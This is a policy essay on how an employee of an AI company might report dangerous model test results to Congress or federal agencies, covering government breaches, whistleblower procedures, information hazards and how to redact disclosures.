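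In the most famous recent case of carelessness, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used Signal on his personal phone to send colleagues details of air strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. He sent them on March 15, 2025, about two hours before the strikes began. The group chat's 19 members included Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, whom the national security adviser had added by mistake, PBS NewsHour reported.

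The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that some of the strike details Hegseth sent matched an email that military commanders had marked Secret the night before. Hegseth argued that he had the authority to declassify the details and that he had sent an unclassified summary. The inspector general accepted that he had this authority, but found that he had broken the department's rules on personal phones and unapproved apps and put American forces at risk. Declassifying the strike times would not have made them less useful to the Houthis.

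Hegseth also had an alternative, since a communications team was on duty day and night to give him secure lines wherever he went. The inspector general called his conduct "only one instance of an identified, DoD-wide issue," according to Breaking Defense (2025).

### Whether either branch is safer

The table sets out what the public knows about the main computer and messaging incidents.

| Incident | Type of system | What outsiders obtained |
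|---|---|---|
| **Congress** | | |
| Budget office, 2025 | Office network, not reported to be classified | Possibly messages involving congressional offices |
| House committee staff, reported 2026 | Ordinary email | Reported access, with no public account of the contents |
| **Agencies** | | |
| Personnel office, 2015 | Unclassified databases | Records on 21.5 million people |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Unclassified networks | Emails from several agencies |
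| Chemical security tool, 2024 | Unclassified database | No evidence of theft, but CISA could not rule it out |
| Signal chat, 2025 | Commercial app on a personal phone | Strike details, which a journalist received by mistake |
| Homeland Security network, 2026 | Unclassified sharing platform | Login credentials, and possibly more |

The agencies' losses look worse than those of Congress, but the agencies have far more employees, computers and records to attack. A fair comparison would need figures that nobody has published, such as the number of successful intrusions per thousand accounts. Spies also choose a target for the information it holds. They might attack a personnel agency to get millions of background files, or the congressional committee that studies China to learn what Congress thinks about the country.

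Discovered breaches are also a biased sample of all breaches. People find the ones that set off alarms, and only if they believe the alarms. If analysts had dismissed a third warning at the Department of Homeland Security, its 2026 breach might not be on the list. The most skilled intruders are probably underrepresented because they leave few traces. The FBI affidavit on QTFY implies successful break-ins at executive agencies but not at the Senate, which could mean that the Senate defended itself better or that investigators had less evidence from its networks.

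Agencies must also disclose more. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires them to notify several congressional committees within seven days of deciding that they have had a major incident. The law covers only the executive branch, so it does not require a House committee to disclose that hackers have read its email. The public learned of the House intrusion from unnamed sources, and the budget office confirmed its own after a newspaper report. Weaker reporting requirements may therefore partly explain why Congress's list is shorter.

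Agencies can be late in reporting break-ins to Congress. In the chemical security case, the department found the intrusion in January but did not decide that it was a major incident until March 25, and it notified Congress four days later. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, is reviewing the 2026 network breach. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* that the office was expected to criticize the department for delays in telling Congress.

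The table includes no classified computer systems, which is encouraging, but governments have strong reasons to keep breaches of these systems secret. In 2008 a flash drive carried malicious software into the American military's classified networks, and the Pentagon did not officially confirm the breach until 2010.

### Why ordinary email is the weak point

Classified networks are separate from the public internet, but an office email system has to accept messages from strangers, because constituents write to Congress and companies write to agencies. Any of these messages could be an attack. *Russian hackers can steal government emails without victims clicking a link* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how a group linked to Russia compromised more than 10 Western organizations with messages that could attack when the recipient only viewed or previewed them. Training aides not to click suspicious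 links would not have stopped these attacks.

Email also multiplies copies. Suppose an engineer sends a committee aide a report containing prompts that make her company's model attack hospital computers. One copy stays in her sent mail and another goes to the aide's inbox, and perhaps to his phone. If he forwards the report to two colleagues and a scientist at CAISSI, the prompts will be in at least five mailboxes on three organizations' systems, and probably in their backups too. An intruder who gets into any one of these mailboxes can search years of messages for a word such as "jailbreak."

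Sending the company's report to an agency instead of a committee would not solve the problem, since the SolarWinds hackers read agency email too. If CAISSI had run the test itself and marked the results Secret, its scientists would have to keep them off ordinary email. The company's report is unmarked, so they could leave it in an inbox.

Encrypting the file before sending it helps only if the password is sent through a different channel. If an engineer emails both, even in separate messages, anyone who has broken into the mailbox can open the file. Before sending anything, she could also ask the recipient where the file will be stored and who will be able to open it. A committee or an agency can keep an unmarked file on a computer with no network connection, in the same locked room as its classified papers, even though no rule requires this.

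## Whether an agency would act on a warning or pass it on

Agencies have lost a lot of sensitive data, but they can do more with a warning than a committee can. Their scientists can check whether it is true, and their officials can sometimes force a company to respond. But agencies may be slow to tell Congress, especially if the warning embarrasses the President or the agency's head.

### What agencies can do with a warning

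In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's model Claude in a Top Secret environment to see whether it would reveal weapons secrets. Neither the company nor a committee could have run this test alone. The next year the agency and the company developed a filter that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported that the filter was 96% accurate in early tests.

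CAISSI, the testing center at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has access to some models before the public does. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. Under its earlier name, it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If an engineer at one of these companies reported that managers had hidden a failed test, the center might already have the model and could repeat the test, although its access depends on the company's cooperation.

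The executive branch has also shown that it can act quickly. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic, which temporarily disabled two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its GPT-5.6 models before release at the government's request, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). AI companies complained that these interventions were improvised. A congressional committee could not have ordered either intervention, because Congress can change what a company may sell only by passing a law.

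As far as the public knows, neither intervention began with an employee's warning, so it is hard to say how the same officials would treat one.

### A law that protects submissions about critical infrastructure

Agencies can make firmer legal promises to companies than committees can. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 covers information, not normally public, about the security of systems such as power grids, hospitals and water supplies. This includes information about possible cyberattacks, a system's ability to resist them, and past or planned repairs. The act applies only to information submitted voluntarily to the Department of Homeland Security, where CISA handles it.

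Suppose an AI company discovers that its model can take over the control software of water utilities. It sends CISA the method, with a written statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects the act's protection. The act then has these effects:

- The department may not release the information, or the company's name, under the Freedom of Information Act.
- Nobody may use the submitted information directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, provided the company acted in good faith.
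- Federal employees may use or disclose it only for the act's purposes, such as analyzing threats and warning about them, unless the company agrees or an exception applies.
- State and local governments that receive a copy may not release it under their own public-records laws.
- The company does not give up trade secret protection by submitting it.
- A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose the job.

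One exception is for criminal investigations. Another lets officials give the information, without the company's consent, to either house of Congress, to a committee or subcommittee whose jurisdiction covers the subject, or to the Government Accountability Office. The act permits this sharing but doesn't require it. It also doesn't mention individual members, so a representative who asked for the water utility method without a committee's backing could expect a refusal.

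The act sets no rules for how a committee must protect what it receives. Its criminal penalty uses much the same wording as the Trade Secrets Act, so it probably doesn't apply to congressional aides. If CISA emailed the method to an ordinary committee, the method would lose most of its legal protection on arrival.

The act is a poor fit for whistleblowers. It refers to the "person or entity" submitting information, which might include an employee acting alone, but Congress wrote it mainly to persuade companies to disclose their weaknesses. It covers the method of attack more clearly than an email in which a manager orders staff to conceal the test, because the email is not obviously about infrastructure security. A company that sent the same file to CAISSI, which is in a different department, would have to rely on more general laws on trade secrets and public records.

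Some lawmakers feared that companies would use the act to hide their failures. Senator Patrick Leahy called it the most severe weakening of the Freedom of Information Act since that law passed. The drafters partly anticipated this objection by letting the government obtain the same information in other ways, such as by subpoena, and use it freely. But an agency is unlikely to seek a document in these ways if it has heard about it only from the company.

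### CAISSI's independence in 2026

In April, CAISI's new director lost the job within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after about three months, according to CyberScoop's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, and the head of NIST has been filling in. It was reported in June that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

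Control was also moving toward the White House. In the spring Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. By October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to both men. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this account to the news site The Information. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, according to the version ABC News published.

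A White House official gave The Information practical reasons for the change, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a need for the center's leaders to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. Supporters also think it could bring the center more prominence and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI, the White House did not answer the specific questions and pointed instead to a new "Super Intelligence Force" and a report on risks that Trump had requested from his science advisers.

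Critics worry that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Nobody has publicly shown that this has happened. But because the center no longer publishes its reports, outsiders can't compare what its scientists found with what the administration did about it.

The center's closeness to the White House could help or hurt a whistleblower. If an engineer warned that foreign hackers were about to steal a model, the message could quickly reach people with the power to respond. A warning that a company was breaking the voluntary safety pact it had signed with Trump might be less welcome, because he had asked the industry to police itself and would have to admit that it hadn't. The engineer who sent that warning might never learn whether the center's scientists had seen it.

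The move could also make the center's staff harder for Congress to question, since presidents often resist letting White House aides testify. But Kratsios and Cairncross hold Senate-confirmed posts, and officials in such posts normally appear before committees.

Congress could give the center a firmer legal basis. An amendment to H.R. 9363 prepared for the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" by statute. An administration would then find it harder to abolish or rename the center, but the center would still answer to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the President can dismiss.

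### The unpublished testing framework

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) explains that the order asks companies to let the government preview powerful new models before releasing them. Officials had until August 1 to write a voluntary framework for the tests. They met the deadline but did not publish the framework.

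Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework gives the government a 30-day preview of the most advanced models. The benchmarks and the thresholds that determine which models are covered are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A few days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, added a detail about the framework's scope, but the public still had no text to check the reports against.

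There are sensible reasons to keep the benchmarks secret, but they do not justify withholding the unclassified text from a committee. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them, and a hostile government could learn which dangers worried American officials most. Congress's rules for classified papers, however, would not apply to the unclassified text. And an employee who doesn't know what a company has promised to submit may not realize that the company is withholding something.

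Lawmakers from both parties have pressed the White House about AI safety. In August some attacked its approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In early September more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to release its framework for testing AI models (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The White House had still not published it on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

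On September 14 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, requested a classified briefing for all senators. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) lists three subjects: how the administration tests advanced models and judges severe risks, how it keeps AI chips and related technology from China, and how it would defend hospitals, water systems and other infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. Schumer said Congress might need to act if the administration did not. In his announcement, he did not give a date or say who would attend.

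The pressure continued after his request. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, also pushed the White House for more oversight and warned of attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). In October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the still-secret framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, also sent a letter, which the committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes as a call for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats.

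By early December, no one had publicly reported that the White House had released the framework or that Schumer's briefing had taken place. Officials could have held the briefing quietly, but a meeting for 100 senators would be hard to keep out of the news.

These requests were mostly letters and statements, which the administration could ignore. The Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so the new committee chairs will be able to seek subpoenas. The White House may still refuse, claiming that its internal deliberations are confidential. The episode suggests that if a whistleblower warned only the executive branch, Congress might wait months for an account of the warning.

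### How a classified complaint reaches Congress

The 1998 whistleblower law sets deadlines for handling complaints about classified intelligence work. An engineer whose company adapts models for a spy agency could complain to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, the watchdog for all the intelligence agencies. The inspector general has 14 days to review the complaint. If it appears credible, the Director of National Intelligence has seven more days to forward it to the intelligence committees, so they should receive it within three weeks. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the engineer can still take it to the committees, but she needs security instructions from the Director first.

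The Director can hold up the complaint. He can argue that it is not legally an "urgent concern", so the seven-day deadline doesn't apply. He can take a long time over the security instructions. He can also withhold parts of the complaint by claiming executive privilege, which is related to the President's disputed claim to control national secrets. The law bars courts from reviewing what the Director and the inspector general do under this procedure, so the engineer cannot sue to speed it up.

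In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's work on AI. If an engineer reported that an intelligence agency was relying on a faulty AI model, Clayton would be responsible for both forwarding her complaint and the policy it criticized.

None of these deadlines apply to an unmarked file about a company's commercial model. If the engineer sends one to CAISI, no comparable procedure requires the center to assess it by a set date or tell a committee that it exists. The laws that require intelligence agencies to keep Congress informed don't cover CAISI, which is a testing center at the Commerce Department.

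### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence official filed a complaint alleging that President Trump was using his office to get Ukraine to interfere in the 2020 election. It centered on a July 25 phone call in which Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, found the complaint urgent and apparently credible. On August 26, 14 days after receiving it, he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence.

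Maguire should have forwarded the complaint by September 2. Instead, he consulted the White House and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which concluded on September 3 that he did not have to. The office reasoned that an urgent concern must involve an intelligence activity under the Director's authority, and this complaint was about the President's diplomacy. Atkinson disagreed, partly because the Director's responsibilities include threats of foreign interference in elections. Nearly 70 other inspectors general later signed a letter criticizing the opinion and warning that it could discourage whistleblowers.

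On September 9 Atkinson told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, without revealing what it alleged. The House committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, subpoenaed Maguire, and the Senate unanimously called for the complaint's release. The committees received it on September 25, which was 23 days after the deadline. Maguire testified the next day that the whistleblower had acted in good faith. He defended the delay by saying that the situation was unprecedented, that the Justice Department's opinion bound him, and that he could not waive the President's privilege himself.

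Trump and his supporters thought the complaint was partisan. Atkinson had noted signs that the whistleblower might favor a rival candidate but still found the complaint credible. The whistleblower had also approached an aide to Schiff's committee before filing it, and Schiff had given the public the impression that there had been no such contact. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020, saying he had lost confidence in him.

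The Justice Department's reasoning would affect some AI complaints more than others. An engineer who reported that an intelligence agency had bought a defective model would be describing an intelligence activity. If she instead reported that a White House aide had pressed CAISSI to change a test result, the Director could argue that the matter did not concern intelligence, even if the result was classified.

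### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The later case took much longer. On February 2, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, had not reached Congress, although an intelligence official had filed it the previous May. The complaint alleged that Gabbard had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department, also for political reasons.

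The whistleblower's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, accused Gabbard's office of blocking the complaint by not providing the security instructions. Mark Warner, the Senate committee's vice chairman, said Congress should have received it within 21 days. In early February the inspector general, Christopher Fox, hand-delivered it to a small group of congressional leaders, with some passages blacked out.

Gabbard called the allegations baseless and denied hiding anything. The acting inspector general who first handled the complaint had decided in June 2025 that the allegations against her did not appear credible, so Gabbard argued that the 21-day limit did not apply. She also said nobody had told her until December 4 that she needed to provide security instructions. Officials blamed the rest of the delay on the material's unusual sensitivity, a change of inspectors general and that fall's long government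 shutdown. The Republican chairmen of both intelligence committees accepted her account.

Gabbard's legal argument is strong if the inspector general's finding was correct, because the seven-day deadline covers only complaints that appear credible. But the law also lets an employee take a rejected complaint to the committees, and this one took more than eight months to reach them. Even by her account, about two of those months passed after she learned that her office had to act. The rest passed while the complaint was with the inspector general's office, which is also part of the executive branch. If an engineer reported a dangerous flaw in a classified model, a similar delay could mean that the agency replaced the model before Congress heard about the flaw.

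The two cases show that the procedure can fail when the complaint is about someone powerful. They became public because people fought over them, and other complaints may have reached the committees on time without anyone reporting it, so the two cases don't show how often the procedure fails.

### Failures that a committee would share

Committees can be partisan too. In both cases, lawmakers, including those who had read the complaint, mostly judged it along party lines. A chair who supports the President could neglect a complaint about CAISSI as easily as a White House official could, and a chair who opposes him could exaggerate a weak complaint. The two parties' joint letters on AI safety suggest that a general warning about attacks on hospitals may divide them less than an accusation against a named official would.

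Congress has even less expertise than the agencies. In 1995 it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on scientific questions. The Government Accountability Office has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019, but that team does not have CAISI's access to unreleased models.

The Senate, like the White House, can be secretive. In 2023 Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine forums on AI with company executives, civil rights groups, unions and academics. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticize him for doing so much of the Senate's work on AI in private and urge the next leader not to do the same. The classified briefing he requested in 2026 would have informed senators, but the public would have learned little from it.

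Committees may also fail to act on what they learn. In September 2026, some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until the House passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). An agency could have warned the makers of vulnerable software that same week.

The agencies' distinctive weakness is that everyone handling a warning works for the same President, who can dismiss the Director, the Commerce Secretary and the inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general at once. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A committee has members from both parties, and its chair can't fire the ones who disagree, so a minority member of an intelligence committee can keep asking about a complaint that the chair would rather drop.

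A whistleblower can make some use of this difference even while the inspector general has her complaint. The law lets her tell members of the intelligence committees, or their staff, that she has filed a complaint and when, without having to describe its contents. Warner or Schiff could not have investigated a complaint from such a message, but either could have kept track of how long ago it was filed and asked the Director where it was.

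## Giving the warning without the dangerous detail

Telling a committee only that a complaint exists reveals almost nothing dangerous, but it gives the committee little to investigate. A complete technical file might prove the complaint, but it could do great harm if it spread. Most useful warnings fall between these extremes, so the person giving one has to decide what to leave out.

### What makes information hazardous

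In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He wrote that people easily overlook these hazards because they are often subtler than physical threats.

Bostrom distinguished several types of information hazard. A "data hazard" comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint for a hydrogen bomb. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea, even without a detailed plan. An "attention hazard" arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous idea that is already public. Leaving the technical pages out of a warning letter therefore removes the data hazard, but an attacker who reads in it that a certain kind of attack works could still learn what to try.

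A disclosure by an AI company's employee usually has three layers:

- the claim, meaning what the employee thinks is wrong and what could follow from it;
- evidence of conduct, such as emails, dates and draft reports that show what the company knew and did;
- technical detail that would let a reader reproduce the danger.

A committee mostly needs evidence of managers' conduct to find out whether they lied. It may need the technical detail, or the opinion of someone it trusts who has read that detail, to find out whether a model is dangerous. These questions are separate because managers who hid a test result they believed was serious behaved badly even if the test later proves faulty.

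The same document often contains both the warning and the dangerous detail. An email in which a manager tells staff to bury a test may quote the prompt that caused the alarm. Blacking out the prompt solves the problem if whoever edits the email recognizes that it is dangerous.

### How Zatko and Haugen divided their disclosures

Twitter fired Peiter Zatko, its head of security, in January 2022. That July he sent a disclosure of about 200 pages, including exhibits, to the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and several congressional committees, according to O'Sullivan, Duffy and Fung in *Ex-Twitter exec blows the whistle, alleging reckless and negligent cybersecurity policies*. *The Washington Post* reported that the committees received a redacted version of the main complaint.

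One of his most sensitive claims was that the Indian government had forced Twitter to put one of its agents on the payroll. According to the *Post*, the supporting information went to the Justice Department's National Security Division and the Senate intelligence committee.

Zatko described Twitter's technical weaknesses in general terms. He alleged that about half the company's employees had access to some critical controls, and that about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software. An attacker could learn from this that Twitter was poorly defended, but would still have to work out how to break in. Twitter called his account a "false narrative."

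In August CNN published the allegations after obtaining the disclosure from a senior Democratic aide in Congress. It is unclear whether anyone had authorized the aide to share it. Zatko had agreed to be publicly identified, so he presumably expected publicity. On September 13 he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee under a subpoena. A transcript from Tech Policy Press shows that the committee issued the subpoena so that the public could hear the details, not because he was reluctant. The committee entered his disclosure into the record without objection.

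*Data Security at Risk* (2022), the Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for the hearing, includes the main complaint with 40 exhibits and a second disclosure with six more. The main exhibits are numbered up to 42, with 12 and 18 missing. The page doesn't explain why, but readers can at least see from the numbering that something is absent and ask about it.

Zatko's complaint appeared on a public website about two months after he filed it privately. He had sent the evidence about the alleged agent separately, so the committees could share or publish the main complaint without exposing that evidence.

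Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, took thousands of pages of internal documents and disclosed them to the SEC in 2021. Her lawyers also gave them to Congress after removing the names of Facebook users and lower-level employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Just what are the 'Facebook Papers'?* (2021). By late October, 17 American news organizations were reporting on the redacted versions. A separate group of European outlets had the same documents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Gizmodo then began publishing documents itself.

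The news organizations said their copies were the versions Congress had received, but didn't say who supplied them. That doesn't show that anyone in Congress leaked them, since Haugen had already given many of the documents to *The Wall Street Journal* herself.

Her lawyers' edits protected people's privacy in every later copy and left the evidence of the company's conduct largely intact. For example, readers of CBS News could learn what Facebook knew without learning any user's name. CBS described a 2019 document about a researcher's dummy account. After a few days of following Facebook's suggestions, the account was shown only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content.

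Whistleblower Aid represented both Zatko and Haugen, so the two cases show one group's methods. Neither disclosure was as dangerous as a working cyberattack would be. Still, an AI company's employee should edit anything she sends to an ordinary committee on the assumption that whatever she leaves in may become public.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies did not identify the encryption methods but said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat." Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that the NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography,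 encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

The NSA had a reason for urgency even if nobody could yet exploit the discoveries. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Upgrading the encryption won't protect data they have already collected.

One strength of the warning was that people could follow its advice without knowing what the companies had found. Replacement standards already existed, and an executive order in June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for moving the government's most important systems to them. British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also backed a faster transition (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Even experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked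 modern encryption advised businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

But the secrecy caused confusion. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) described the NSA as disagreeing with the rest of the government about whether the threat was immediate. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) went further than the agencies' statements.

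At first, outsiders also couldn't tell whether the warning referred to research Anthropic had published on November 30, which described a theoretical quantum attack on the new standards. On December 3, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had said the discovery was separate from that research, "new" and "valid." He would not say which methods it affected. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation was not entirely independent. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, cites press reports that unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warnings.

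The missing detail also made it harder to set priorities. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved, including some widely used to secure websites and sign software, but did not say whether anyone had weakened them. A hospital that could afford to replace only one system this year would not know which to choose, and a hostile intelligence service could search the list for clues.

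Anthropic's published research also followed two weeks of rumors, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. The company showed its results to outside cryptographers and the government, then released four papers that anyone could check. Martin reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that Anthropic's attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Anthropic could publish safely because the attack was impractical. If the unpublished discoveries would help someone read today's messages, publishing them before people had changed their encryption could cause the harm the warning was meant to prevent.

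### Judging a claim without seeing the proof

A committee that accepts a claim it cannot check may damage a company over a mistake, or let the company's experts persuade it that a real danger doesn't exist. Fortune (2022) raised a similar concern about Zatko's complaint, noting that many of his arguments relied on secondhand knowledge, opinion and claims without public evidence. Parts of the complaint were redacted, so it was too early to judge its merits fully.

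However, *Fortune* mainly wanted proof that Twitter's executives had intentionally misled regulators, and instructions for breaking into Twitter's servers would not have supplied it. The objection is therefore stronger when a whistleblower says that a model is dangerous than when she says that managers lied about it. A committee has several ways to check whether a model is dangerous without taking a copy of the method.

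**Reading in place.** Committee staff can read the file where the company keeps it and leave without a copy. Hawley's subcommittee could do this with OpenAI's attack logs. This would prevent an aide from forwarding the file or losing it, but the aide could still remember a short prompt and repeat it to someone.

The company might also show the staff an altered file. An employee with lawful access to the original could guard against this by giving the committee the file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the contents. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct a long document from its hash. The staff could calculate the hash of the file they were shown and check that it matches the employee's.

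Reading the material where it is held achieves little if the reader cannot judge it. An aide trained in law, for example, might not be able to evaluate 50 pages of biology. The committee could instead send an independent scientist and ask for written answers to a few narrow questions, such as whether the test was sound and whether its results supported the company's public statements. The answers need not include the method.

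An expert doesn't need a clearance to read an unmarked company file, although a cleared expert has at least passed a background check. The committee should also find out whether the expert works for a competitor and get a written promise of confidentiality. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's results early are a partial precedent, but other people could check their judgment once the papers were public. Nobody could check the committee's expert that way, so it would be wise to let each party choose an expert.

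An agency can confirm to the committee that a finding is real, as Whitehouse did to reporters about the encryption discovery. If the agency already has the method, this exposes it to the fewest new people. The committee should ask whether the agency repeated the test or only read the company's account, and whether any of its scientists disagreed. The agency's confirmation is less reliable if the complaint concerns the agency itself or embarrasses the White House, to which CAISSI's staff have been reporting.

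A company could also demonstrate the result for some claims while keeping the method secret. If it said it could break a certain kind of encryption, a skeptic could encrypt a message and ask the company to read it. This would not work for a discovery that weakened the encryption only in theory, and demonstrating a claim about biological weapons would be far too dangerous.

When the danger is in dispute, an independent expert who reads the file where it is kept is usually the best choice, because the committee gets a technical judgment that doesn't depend on the company or the President's appointees. If attackers might soon find a software flaw, it makes more sense to ask an agency first and bring in an expert later.

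### An example: suppressed results on biological misuse

Suppose a biologist at an AI company helps test whether a new model could give an untrained person meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The result exceeds the company's limit for releasing a model. A month later, the company publishes a safety report that puts the model below the limit, and she believes managers suppressed the test. She could be mistaken, because her colleagues may have found a fault in the test and rerun it without telling her.

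She should see a lawyer before she discloses anything. The "substantial and specific danger" standard in the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act might cover her report. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law has applied this standard to government employees for decades, and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. California's SB 53 already protects some AI safety disclosures, but only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Biological misuse is one of the few dangers that could plausibly reach that threshold.

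She could divide her information like this:

| Recipient | What the biologist provides |
|---|---|
| An ordinary committee, such as Senate Commerce | The date and general purpose of the test, whether the result exceeded the company's limit, who received it, the company's public statement, and emails with the technical passages blacked out |
| An intelligence committee | Usually nothing, unless the case involves classified work or signs that a foreign government is misusing the model |
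| CAISSI or another agency with suitable scientists | The claim, the internal name of the test, the version of the model, and where the company keeps the questions and results |
| Nobody | The model's dangerous answers, and any notes in which she corrected their mistakes |

The committee can begin with the claim and the evidence of conduct. She should also give it a list of what she has left out and why, as the Senate committee behind the *Inspector General Act* expected of agencies. For example, she could write "four pages of model answers, held by the company" without describing the answers. Before she hands over the unmarked emails, the committee could agree to treat them as executive session material.

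If she later found evidence that a foreign intelligence service had been asking the model similar questions, she could take it to an intelligence committee. The committee would still not need the model's answers. If the evidence came from a classified project, she would have to follow the rules for classified material.

The agency needs more detail than the committee, but she doesn't have to supply it herself. CAISSI can ask the company for the questions, repeat the test on the model and produce its own answers in a secure place. Copying the original answers onto a flash drive would create another dangerous file and give the agency's scientists little they couldn't get themselves.

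This plan could fail because CAISSI depends on the company's cooperation, and managers who suppressed a test might also delete the records of it. The committee should tell the company early, in writing, to preserve its records, and issue a subpoena if it refuses. A letter naming one obscure test might reveal who complained, so it would be safer to cover every dangerous-capability test of that model over several months.

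If the company replies that the test was faulty, the committee can check the emails to see whether anyone mentioned the fault before the safety report came out, or only after the committee's letter arrived. If the emails don't settle the matter, an independent biologist could read the test at the company and tell both parties' staff whether the fault was real, so the staff would not have to read the model's answers.
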